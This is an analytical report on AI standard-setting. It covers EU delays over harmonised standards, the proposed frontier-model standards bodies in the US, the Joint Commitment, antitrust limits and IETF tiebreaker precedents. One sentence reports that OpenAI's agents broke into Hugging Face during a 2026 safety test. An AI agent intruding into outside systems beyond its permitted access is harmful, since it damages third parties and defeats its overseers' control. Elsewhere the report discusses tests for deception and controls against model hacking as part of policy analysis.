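On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. This was fair to companies, which would otherwise have to follow a law whose details were missing. But it also gave anyone who disliked the rules a reason to slow down the standards, because doing so could postpone the rules.

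In the earlier war of attrition between two designs, winning was worth 10, losing was worth 6, and waiting cost each company 0.6 a year. If each year of delay also saves a company 0.3 in compliance costs, waiting costs only 0.3 a year, and the mean delay doubles from 3.3 years to 6.7. If delay saves 0.6 or more a year, neither side has any reason to concede. There is no public evidence that members of JTC 21 stalled for this reason, but a rule that rewards stalling is still a risk.

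The adopted law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets fixed dates. Rules for systems such as hiring software will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year late. A recital in the agreed text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), lists the "delayed preparation of standards" as part of the background. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of rules was originally due to apply.

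With fixed dates, companies lose by delaying the standards, because they will have to prove compliance without them if the committee is late again. However, the EU has already moved the dates once, and companies may expect it to do so again.

### The Commission's power to write the rules

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" in place of JTC 21's standards if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity. The Commission could therefore resolve a deadlock, whereas none of the bodies in the earlier cases had a regulator that could do so.

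The threat does not seem to have produced quick agreement. The Commission extended the first deadline after CEN and CENELEC missed it, and the EU postponed the law as the extended deadline approached. The Technical Board may have acted in October 2025 partly to keep the Commission from taking over the work, but it publicly cited only the urgent demand for standards and the need to deliver them on time.

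The threat of common specifications may be weak. Commission officials would need much the same technical knowledge as JTC 21 to write them, and many of the people who have it already sit on that committee. Under a recital in the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should also consider, before adopting common specifications, whether technical complexity caused the delay, and JTC 21 can make a good case that it did.

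Some committee members might also have less reason to compromise because they would prefer the Commission's text. They may agree with Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, who argue that the Commission should take charge of digital standards that attract significant political disagreement. Yeung and Shaw worry that well-funded companies can shape the current process, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

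Even a neutral Commission could encourage companies to wait. In the two-design example, a company that concedes today gets 6. If it expects the Commission to pick either design with equal probability in a year, waiting is worth about 7.2 at a 10 percent discount rate, so it would hold out until the Commission decided. That would still be better than a contest lasting several years, but the backstop would have replaced agreement instead of speeding it up.

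### JTC 21 and the international committee

ISO and IEC have their own joint AI committee, SC 42, whose work JTC 21 could in principle have adopted. SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing 48 more. It leads several projects that the two committees run in parallel, including one on logging events in AI systems.

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. It does not cover everything the AI Act demands of a quality management system, as the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286 and is adopting ISO/IEC 42001 separately. It had also declined to develop two of the main standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). People involved in JTC 21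 write the newsletter, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides its secretariat.

The result is mild fragmentation. A company that sells AI worldwide may want a certificate for the international standard and then need to meet the European one as well. The split arose because the European committee has to meet specific legal requirements, not because a group of companies walked out. A tiebreaker between the two committees could not have removed those requirements.

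### What standards experts told researchers

The Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi gives the fullest account of how AI standards experts see these problems. Using fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as their case study, they interviewed people who write standards in formal bodies, people in competing organisations such as industry consortia, and people in governments and companies who use standards. They chose interviewees with different positions partly because people who write standards have an interest in their own organisation's work. One interviewee said that to some standards writers, "everything looks like a nail" for ISO to hammer.

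Interviewees thought that small companies, civil society groups and poorer countries participated too little. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Some said that large companies place experts on several countries' national committees, which can give one company influence over several votes in ISO and IEC.

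Efforts to include more people brought in newcomers who could not attend regularly and who reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed, much as newcomers did in AIPREF. Roberts and Ziosi suggest steady funding and better training rather than excluding them.

Fairness was hard to agree on. Under an American rule of thumb, hiring is potentially discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the most successful group's. For example, an employer that accepts 50 percent of male applicants should accept at least 40 percent of female applicants. One interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. The rule also works only for systems that make countable decisions, such as whom to interview. A chatbot writes text on any subject, and researchers have not settled how to measure whether that text is fair.

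These interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong and how. They cannot show how common each problem is, because Roberts and Ziosi chose the sample for variety and do not claim it is representative. The study also does not measure how long any of these problems delayed a project. It mainly concerns international standards, so its findings apply to JTC 21 only by analogy.

### Separating the causes of delay

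Conflicting interests are the only cause of delay that counts as a coordination failure in the earlier models, and they certainly exist in JTC 21. Companies that must pay for compliance want lighter rules than many consumer groups do. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that people representing corporate interests made up 56 percent of the national AI standards experts in France, 50 percent in the United Kingdom and 58 percent in the Netherlands (Euronews, 2025). By December 2025, the group writing the risk management standard was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions.

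Neither figure measures conflict well. A committee with many corporate experts may agree easily, and a request for reconsideration may be about an unclear definition. The unanimous vote on quality management shows that the same mixture of interests can agree on some subjects. There is also no public record of two fixed camps blocking each other, as there was for ultrawideband.

A public record of that kind may not exist, because JTC 21 works largely in private. A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, that the committee's minutes, its members and their interests were not public. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until the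 records are open, outsiders cannot do for JTC 21 the analysis that Simcoe did for the IETF. They could then compare the standards that carry legal weight with the committee's technical reports, which do not.

Some of the delay comes from unsettled science. The secretariat describes the standards as highly complex and the first of their kind. Quality management may have come first because a committee can agree on how a company should keep its records without knowing how to measure bias in a chatbot. A tiebreaker could choose a measure of bias without ensuring that it is a good one.

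The Commission mainly blames a shortage of technical expertise, as its representatives told JTC 21 at a November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen for which about 200 people had registered. Two months earlier, the secretariat had noted that many experts joining the committee were new to drafting standards, and a progress report at the time said the datasets project needed more contributions. The Commission's explanation is plausible, but it also draws attention away from the unrealistic deadline it had set.

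Procedure added months even where nobody disagreed. ISO registered the international draft on logging on 17 September 2025, but the ballot opened only in November, after a translation period, and closed the following February. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) also records that the cybersecurity group finished aligning its draft with the other groups that autumn. The Commission then reviewed the draft and found that it would not yet qualify as a harmonised standard, so the drafters had to rewrite much of it. The Commission now checks drafts before the enquiry, which should catch such problems earlier. It has also proposed a regulation to replace the EU's 2012 standardisation law, and Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

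Conflict does not appear to be the main cause, but the public evidence for this is weak because most of it comes from the Commission and the secretariat, which would both rather describe a hard technical task than a quarrel. The same uncertainty applies to the October measures. A small drafting group helps if too many people are arguing over the text, but it does little about missing research and may exclude people whose knowledge the committee needs.

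### Whether formal bodies can keep up with frontier AI

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that formal standards bodies are poorly placed to deal with the most capable AI models. SC 42 starts work only when its members propose it, and ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can revise one sooner. The paper suggests that government AI safety institutes could write some standards among themselves. It rates a group of like-minded governments as quick and expert but low in legitimacy, and a global body like SC 42 as the reverse.

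Roberts and Ziosi similarly recommend that formal bodies write general rules for well-understood, "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" matters, such as methods for testing new models, to faster organisations. ISO and IEC have quicker procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval, but these are still slow compared with AI development. They also involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to get its own preferences adopted.

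JTC 21's record fits this division of labour. It finished a standard on how companies manage their work while its standards on bias, datasets and cybersecurity remained in draft. A management standard also stays useful for longer. Interviewees in the Oxford study said that a certificate for a language model may lose its value soon after an auditor issues it, because the developer keeps changing the model, and that certifying the organisation may make more sense. However, a well-managed company can still release a dangerous model if nobody has agreed how to test for the danger.

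As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, so the European process for them had not started. The Commission points their developers to the EU code of practice instead, but following the code does not bring a presumption of conformity. According to the Oxford interviewees, OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the formal standards committees and preferred to work in newer, faster organisations.

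## Safety standards among frontier developers

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a safety organisation for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. By September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were planning another organisation to write safety standards, while Meta's chief executive argued that each company should handle safety itself.

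### What the Frontier Model Forum can require

The forum mostly does research and gives advice. In Google's founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies promised to identify good safety practices, build a public library of tests, and help companies and governments share information about risks. The forum has since published reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about threats and flaws.

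To join, a company must build and release frontier models, show "strong commitment" to their safety and be willing to help with joint projects. The announcement contains no test for members and no penalty for ignoring the forum's advice. It also contains no voting rule, because the founders left the charter and governance until later.

The Frontier Model Forum requires so little of its members that it has few reasons to deadlock. A member that dislikes a recommendation can let it through and then ignore it. Forum members scored well on the 2023 White House commitments, but those commitments also suited them better than they suited other companies.

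The announcement defines frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every model that already exists, so the members must have applied it more loosely. That did no harm while membership brought few duties, but a loose definition becomes a serious problem once it is used to decide who has to submit to testing.

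### Hassabis's proposal

By the summer of 2026 the US government was intervening in model releases without a settled procedure. In May President Trump called off an executive order on AI on the day he was due to sign it. The order would have set up a voluntary review of models. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* cites media reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned that the review could one day become mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also called the president, which Musk denied.

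In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent arrangement. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It would work as follows:

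- The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores above a threshold counts as "frontier", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer publishes the weights.
- Developers share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
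- Sharing is voluntary at first. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
- If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

The industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority on the board, which could let them settle disputes between rival companies, depending on the voting rule. He did not specify that rule.

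The idea quickly attracted support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the idea's backers and quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling it "thoughtful". Even Sacks thought it had merit compared with direct government regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory.

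However, the heads of the leading companies disagreed on enforcement. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. He wanted it to be patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

### The plan that stalled in Washington

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the SEC would oversee the new body. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations.

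The government already had a testing centre, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had dropped its original choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. On 4 August the White House went through a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

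Officials told the main AI companies about the FINRA-style plan in mid-August. Trump called Zuckerberg during the week of 17 August, and Zuckerberg raised concerns about the plan. Accounts of the call come from unnamed people. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. But *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) says that he did not ask Trump to drop it, but argued that the body's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach.

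The White House was also considering a weaker scheme, based on the film industry's voluntary age ratings. According to 张 in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, Sacks promoted it on a podcast on 21 August and argued that film ratings had prevented more intrusive government controls. Industry would have run either scheme, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*.

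Neither scheme went ahead that summer. The fullest account of what happened next is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. It attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says that a draft executive order lacked support inside the administration. Both could be true, since the two executives' opposition would give sceptical officials another reason to hold back.

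According to the Chinese summary, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. The companies had wanted the government's backing partly because they could not bind their competitors without it, and asking them to agree first did not solve that problem.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 12 September Amodei publicly called for AI companies to slow down and coordinate on testing and audits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a joint standards body, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on one, based on Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

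Most details about the group come from anonymous sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They said the companies planned to call the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. No launch had been publicly announced by early December.

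SAFA would reportedly have four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out what companies must do to keep their earlier voluntary promises
- set qualifications for independent auditors

The third task may be the most useful, because some of the 2023 commitments were too vague to score reliably. Precise wording would make it easier to see which developers had kept their promises, even if nobody could punish those that hadn't.

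When the reports appeared, the working group had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test frontier models adequately and wanted to supplement its tests, but the two organisations had not agreed how to divide the work. CAISI relies on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to models, and SAFA would presumably do the same at first.

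The membership rules were also unsettled. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need testing. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to be in the first round. The standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. None of the reports explained what SAFA could do to a company that failed a test or refused to take one.

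The list of possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR. But the working group had not yet approached everyone on the list, so the list is weak evidence of who would run SAFA or how independent SAFA would be.

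A better membership rule would also not solve the technical problem of how to assess frontier models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach the top of existing benchmarks, and testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are. A tiebreaker could not fix this either, as with JTC 21's work on bias.

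### What Meta and Nvidia objected to

Zuckerberg's objections go beyond the design of a standards body. In a July interview with The New York Times, summarised in ANI's *Zuckerberg Criticizes AI Rivals for Tight Control* (2026), he said that developing AI under tight control would be like "abandoning our values". He wanted everyone to have access to powerful AI and doubted that a single benevolent system was a good goal.

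In an August essay, Zuckerberg argued that any policy that could delay a model's release, even by a month, would seriously endanger America's lead over China. Hassabis's 30-day review would not necessarily add 30 days, because a company could run it alongside its own final tests. If it did add a month, participating American companies would all be delayed equally, but they would lose a month to Chinese companies and to American companies outside the scheme. Zuckerberg's objection is therefore stronger against a voluntary scheme than against one that applies to every model sold in the United States.

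In September, Zuckerberg said that safety was up to each company, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports him saying that a company could pause its own work if it had concerns, and that demand would push companies to make their models safe.

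Customer demand works less well when the harm falls on other people, as with the factory's distant neighbours in the earlier example. During a safety test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. The break-in harmed Hugging Face rather than OpenAI's customers. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the incident, so the courts may provide some of the pressure that customers do not.

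Huang's position is less clear. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes Huang's view that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". On 14 September Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and "not grounded on science". Someone could agree with him about those predictions and still want a common test for hacking ability. The claim that Huang opposed new AI rules is based on The Information's reporting.

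Both executives have commercial reasons for their views. Nvidia sells chips for training models, and Meta competes with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies behind SAFA. But those companies also have commercial interests, and a rule that suits a company may be good or bad for everyone else.

### The fear of a closed club

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Others in the industry feared that SAFA would make it harder for new companies to compete, especially developers of open models.

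Hassabis's proposal addresses part of this concern. It exempts models below the frontier, so most start-ups would not pay for testing, and it gives open-source representatives seats on the board. Hassabis also expects the "frontier" label to carry prestige, which could hurt the exempt companies if customers treat a SAFA test as a mark of quality.

Leaving Meta and the open-model developers out of the first round spares them the cost of testing, but it may also leave them without a say in rules that will later apply to them. When they join, they will have good reason to reopen the text, as latecomers did in AIPREF.

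Even a neutral rule may affect open models more. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can fix or withdraw it, while a developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies. This is a good safety reason to test open models carefully before release, but it would also make a requirement to fix serious flaws after release much harder for their developers to meet. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether SAFA had adopted such a rule to prevent harm or to hold back competitors, particularly if only closed-model companies had written it.

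A threshold based on benchmarks would also cover companies that SAFA could not easily reach. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Hassabis's plan, Moonshot would eventually have needed approval to sell in the United States, but an organisation without government backing could only invite the company to take part.

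### The Joint Commitment

In late September, Trump met AI executives at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI then signed a four-point plan called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports these promises:

- adopt controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends
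- give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking or wrongly entering computer systems
- have outsiders assess the company against broad requirements
- have an independent committee of the board review internal reports on the company's controls

The White House announced no way to enforce these promises. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that break their public promises, as the Do Not Track case showed.

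Zuckerberg, who had resisted a coordinated approach two weeks earlier, called the plan "a start". Huang saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and said developers were "moving together as one".

| Plan in 2026 | Government oversight | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal agency | Yes, the agency is part of the government | Yes, from the first day |
| Hassabis's standards body | Yes | Later, once the tests prove reliable |
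| White House FINRA-style plan | Yes, by the SEC | Not settled in public |
| SAFA, as reported | No | None described |
| Joint Commitment | No | No |

The Joint Commitment has the widest support of the plans in the table and requires the least. It leaves out the points in dispute, which were a common test, a deadline for sharing a model and a definition of "frontier". Meta had objected to anything that might delay a release, and none of the four promises requires a delay.

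### What competitors may agree on

Competing companies that set safety rules together also have to consider antitrust law. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects in detail, but they usually judge standard-setting by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. The table gives a rough guide to how this applies to AI companies.

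| Joint act | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Agree on a test method or a form for reporting incidents | Low, if outsiders can take part and companies remain free to do more |
| Warn each other about security flaws | Low, if they do not exchange prices or product plans |
| Set qualifications for auditors | Low to moderate, depending on whether the criteria shut out competitors |
| Refuse to deal with companies that fail a test | High, because this could be an unlawful boycott |
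| Agree to delay releases or slow down training | High, because this limits what customers can buy |

A company does not need permission to slow down on its own. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. That promise is lawful if OpenAI made the decision independently, but it becomes legally risky if it depends on Google and Anthropic doing the same. A company worried about losing ground would naturally want that condition.

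Good intentions are not a sufficient defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down would make a rather similar argument, that competition forces them to release models before they are safe.

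Gomez's concern about exclusion also has a precedent. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to attend a fire-safety association's meeting and vote against plastic pipes, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust law for this conduct. A safety body run by three companies would therefore need good evidence for any rule that hurt a competitor.

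By going ahead without the government, the companies gave up a possible enforcer and possibly some protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court exempted brokers' fixed commissions from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to supervise them. It is uncertain whether a court would extend this reasoning to AI, which is far outside the SEC's usual work.

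The Straits Times reported that Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported a slowdown in September. Similar public statements, combined with private talks about a standards body, could lead a court or regulator to ask whether the companies had agreed on more than safety tests, although neither proves an agreement.

Congress could exempt some safety work from antitrust law. Companies can write a common incident report without an exemption, but an agreement to pause training would probably need one.

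Guidance from regulators may be enough for ordinary standard-setting. Regulators could specify which discussions they consider legally safe without giving companies a general licence to cooperate. Their guidance would not stop private lawsuits, though, so cautious lawyers might still keep their companies away from anything that resembled a joint slowdown.

### Deadlock, fragmentation and non-adoption so far

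The clearest deadlock of 2026 was in Washington, where Trump cancelled one order in May and the administration had not settled on a plan by September. The disputes over how much power a new body should have took place in private, so the public record does not show whether a few opponents blocked a plan that most officials wanted.

There is no public evidence that SAFA's founders have tried to agree on a detailed standard, or that they have deadlocked over one. They are most likely to deadlock over the definition of "frontier" and the pass mark for dangerous abilities, since both determine which company has to delay its products. Three companies that already want an agreement should find it easier to agree than six would, but none of the reports describes a tiebreaker.

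Standard-setting has begun to fragment among organisations with overlapping aims, such as the Frontier Model Forum, CAISI and SAFA, although the standards themselves have not yet diverged. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* adds to this list the European code of practice, the British AI Security Institute and laws in California, New York and Illinois. These can complement each other if a company can use one set of test results for several of them. Meta, Cohere and the open-model developers might start a rival body with lighter rules, but this is only a prediction based on the forum-shopping model.

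Companies have already failed to adopt parts of the 2023 commitments, since many showed no public evidence of keeping some of their promises. SAFA cannot yet have this problem because it has no standard for companies to adopt. The Joint Commitment is only about two months old, and its terms are so broad that a company could claim to have met most of them with controls it already had.

The six signatures show that Meta and Nvidia will publicly accept outside assessment and board oversight as responsible practice. Journalists, investors and perhaps courts can hold them to that. The companies may still disagree about what an assessor should test or what should happen after a bad result. Fearon's model predicts quick agreement when nobody expects enforcement, but companies that intended to keep such easy promises would have signed just as quickly.

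## Designs for settling disputes and binding members

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no publicly known way to break ties or penalize members. Engineers have tried several ways of settling disputes, and industry bodies for stockbrokers and nuclear power companies have found ways to bind their members.

### The IETF's experimental tiebreakers

The IETF has had written procedures for breaking deadlocks since 2004. *Alternative Decision Making Processes for Consensus-Blocked Decisions in the IETF* (Hardie, 2004) set out four methods for a working group that agrees a decision is needed but cannot agree on what it should be.

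| Method | Who decides | How |
|---|---|---|
| External review team | Five outsiders, chosen at random if more than five volunteer | Each ranks the proposals within about a month |
| Mixed review team | Five such outsiders, a chair from outside the group, and one representative of each proposal | The same |
| Short straw | One participant in the working group, chosen at random from volunteers | Names the winning proposal |
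| Random assignment | Chance | Normally only for choices with no technical content, such as an arbitrary label |

The five outsiders cannot include anyone who has posted to the group's mailing list in the past twelve months, and only a limited number of them can come from the same employer.

It is harder for one camp to gain a majority on a five-person team than to have one of its members draw the short straw. A camp that supplies 20 percent of a large pool of volunteers has a 20 percent chance of drawing the short straw but only a 6 percent chance of a majority on the team. At 40 percent of the volunteers, its chances are 40 and 32 percent. Anyone who sends one message to the mailing list qualifies for the short straw, so a company that expected a deadlock could sign up its staff in time.

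But the group must first reach rough consensus to use one of these methods. Critics called the methods useless or nearly so for this reason, according to the *Document Action* from the IESG, the IETF's steering group. The IESG approved the document anyway because it saw no compelling argument that the methods would do harm. Hardie replied to the critics that asking the group whether to use a method would make participants choose between getting a result and failing.

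Hardie later had a chance to test this as one of three chairs of the WebRTC group, which deadlocked over video codecs. The chairs' *Video Codec Selection Plan* named the 2004 methods as the fallback if consensus failed. When it did fail, the chairs proposed an external review team. Westerlund (2013) explained in *Proposed Video Selection Process* that they had dropped the idea by 21 November 2013 because they believed the group would not consent to it. A week later, Ted Lemon suggested in the thread *Alternative decision process in RTCWeb* at least asking participants whether they would accept a coin toss.

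No working group is known to have completed any of the four methods, though one could have done so unnoticed. The IETF still lists Hardie's document as experimental.

The earlier example of two companies with rival designs helps explain the refusals. A coin toss is worth 8 to each company, compared with 6 from a long wait. But a company that expects its rival to give way next month expects almost 10, so it refuses the coin toss. Few companies can be that confident before anybody has written a proposal. A body that wants a tiebreaker should therefore adopt it in the founding charter, before members know which side of a dispute they will be on.

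### A coin toss and its aftermath

The IETF's Softwire group did leave a question to chance in 2012, apparently without using Hardie's procedure. The group was choosing how to carry traffic with old-style internet addresses across newer networks. The chair's slides, *Questions for Stateless Solution Selection*, cited an old design principle that engineers should choose one way of doing something when there are several. Two of the candidates, MAP-E and MAP-T, were closely related, and the group was split over whether to count them as one solution or two.

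The chair, Suresh Krishnan, who now co-chairs AIPREF, asked the IETF's area directors to toss a coin. After the toss, the group agreed by ordinary consensus to make MAP-E the standard and publish MAP-T as experimental.

In *map-t to proposed standard rather than experimental*, Després (2014) conceded that the toss was not a technical procedure but thought it had worked well because a clear consensus followed. MAP-T's designers disagreed, and one of them, Dec (2014), argued in *The coin toss* that the toss had in effect put their design on the experimental track without a technical reason. Krishnan replied that the toss had decided only whether there would be one solution or two. That was accurate, but the later choice between the two would not have arisen if the coin had landed the other way.

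The losing side kept arguing, and the IETF reopened the question in 2014. In July 2015 it published MAP-T as a proposed standard too, in *Mapping of Address and Port using Translation (MAP-T)* by Li, Bao and colleagues. The toss got the group moving but did not produce the single standard the group had wanted.

People who lose a coin toss have no reason to think the winning option is better, so they have little reason to stop arguing. Random choice is easier to defend for a narrow question on which either answer would do. It would be hard to defend for a safety test, where one option may catch dangers the other misses.

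### Editors, votes and partial standards

An editor with the final say can decide faster than a panel and knows the subject better, but is open to capture because the editor usually works for one of the companies in the dispute. A body can reduce this risk by requiring the editor to explain decisions publicly and letting somebody else remove the editor. WHATWG checks its editors by requiring support from two browser makers. A similar check would do harm in a safety standard because the companies that bear the cost of complying could veto any demanding rule, so an editor of safety rules should answer to people who do not sell the product.

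A vote after a fixed time is more open, but companies can recruit voters. The WebRTC chairs tried to prevent this when they proposed a ranked vote after dropping the review team. Only people who had taken part by the day before the announcement could vote, and every ballot would be published afterwards.

Ranked voting has a less obvious weakness, which is that it can eliminate a compromise. Suppose 100 people choose between codec A, codec B and requiring both:

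| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | Both | B |
| 40 | B | Both | A |
| 15 | Both | A | B |

The chairs' method, instant-runoff voting, eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice. "Both" is eliminated, its 15 votes move to A, and A wins by 60 to 40. But 55 of the 100 voters prefer "both" to A, and 60 prefer it to B, so a method that compares the options in pairs would have chosen "both", the compromise.

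Something like this might have happened in the WebRTC group. According to the chairs' summary of the straw poll, reproduced in *Video codecs and the staw poll* (Holmberg, 2014), well over half the participants supported each codec, each drew a similar number of objections, and there was no obvious support for requiring both. Ten months later the group agreed to require both. A binding vote that winter could easily have chosen one codec instead.

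The WebRTC chairs instead started with the part the group agreed on. They shelved the codec question until 29 September 2014 and began writing the rest of the video document. A group that does this may never return to the hard part. The AI companies' Joint Commitment, for instance, set no date for returning to the points it left out. The date the WebRTC chairs set made it harder for either side to drop the question.

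Adam Roach, who proposed the compromise, had first been brought in by the group as a neutral mediator in March 2012, but that attempt failed. In *MTI Video Codec*, Roach (2014) wrote that "we're all tired of this". He had already checked that representatives of Cisco, Google and Mozilla would accept the proposal. Mediation seems to have worked only once the companies were tired of waiting.

Some participants objected to the promise to reconsider part of the rule if one codec proved royalty-free, because the IETF could not bind its future participants. According to *revisiting MTI* (Turner, 2014), the chair replied that a later consensus could change this text like any other. Such a clause is useful when two sides disagree about something that will become clear later. AI developers, for example, could agree to adopt a test and to drop it if it fails to predict real incidents.

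### How FINRA binds stockbrokers

None of these methods makes companies follow the resulting text. FINRA, on which Hassabis modelled his proposal, can penalise stockbrokers who break its rules.

American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A broker who dislikes its rules therefore cannot join another association instead. Members fund FINRA through fees, without taxpayers' money, according to its *Financial Reports and Policies*. Its board includes representatives of member firms and the public (FINRA, 2026).

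The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rule changes. Brokers can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA uses its powers regularly. From 2020 to 2024, it expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 people, according to totals calculated from its *Key Statistics*. Over the same years, it ordered about $402 million in fines and repayment of profits, and another $130 million in restitution. In 2024 alone, it referred 1,369 cases of suspected market abuse to the SEC and other authorities.

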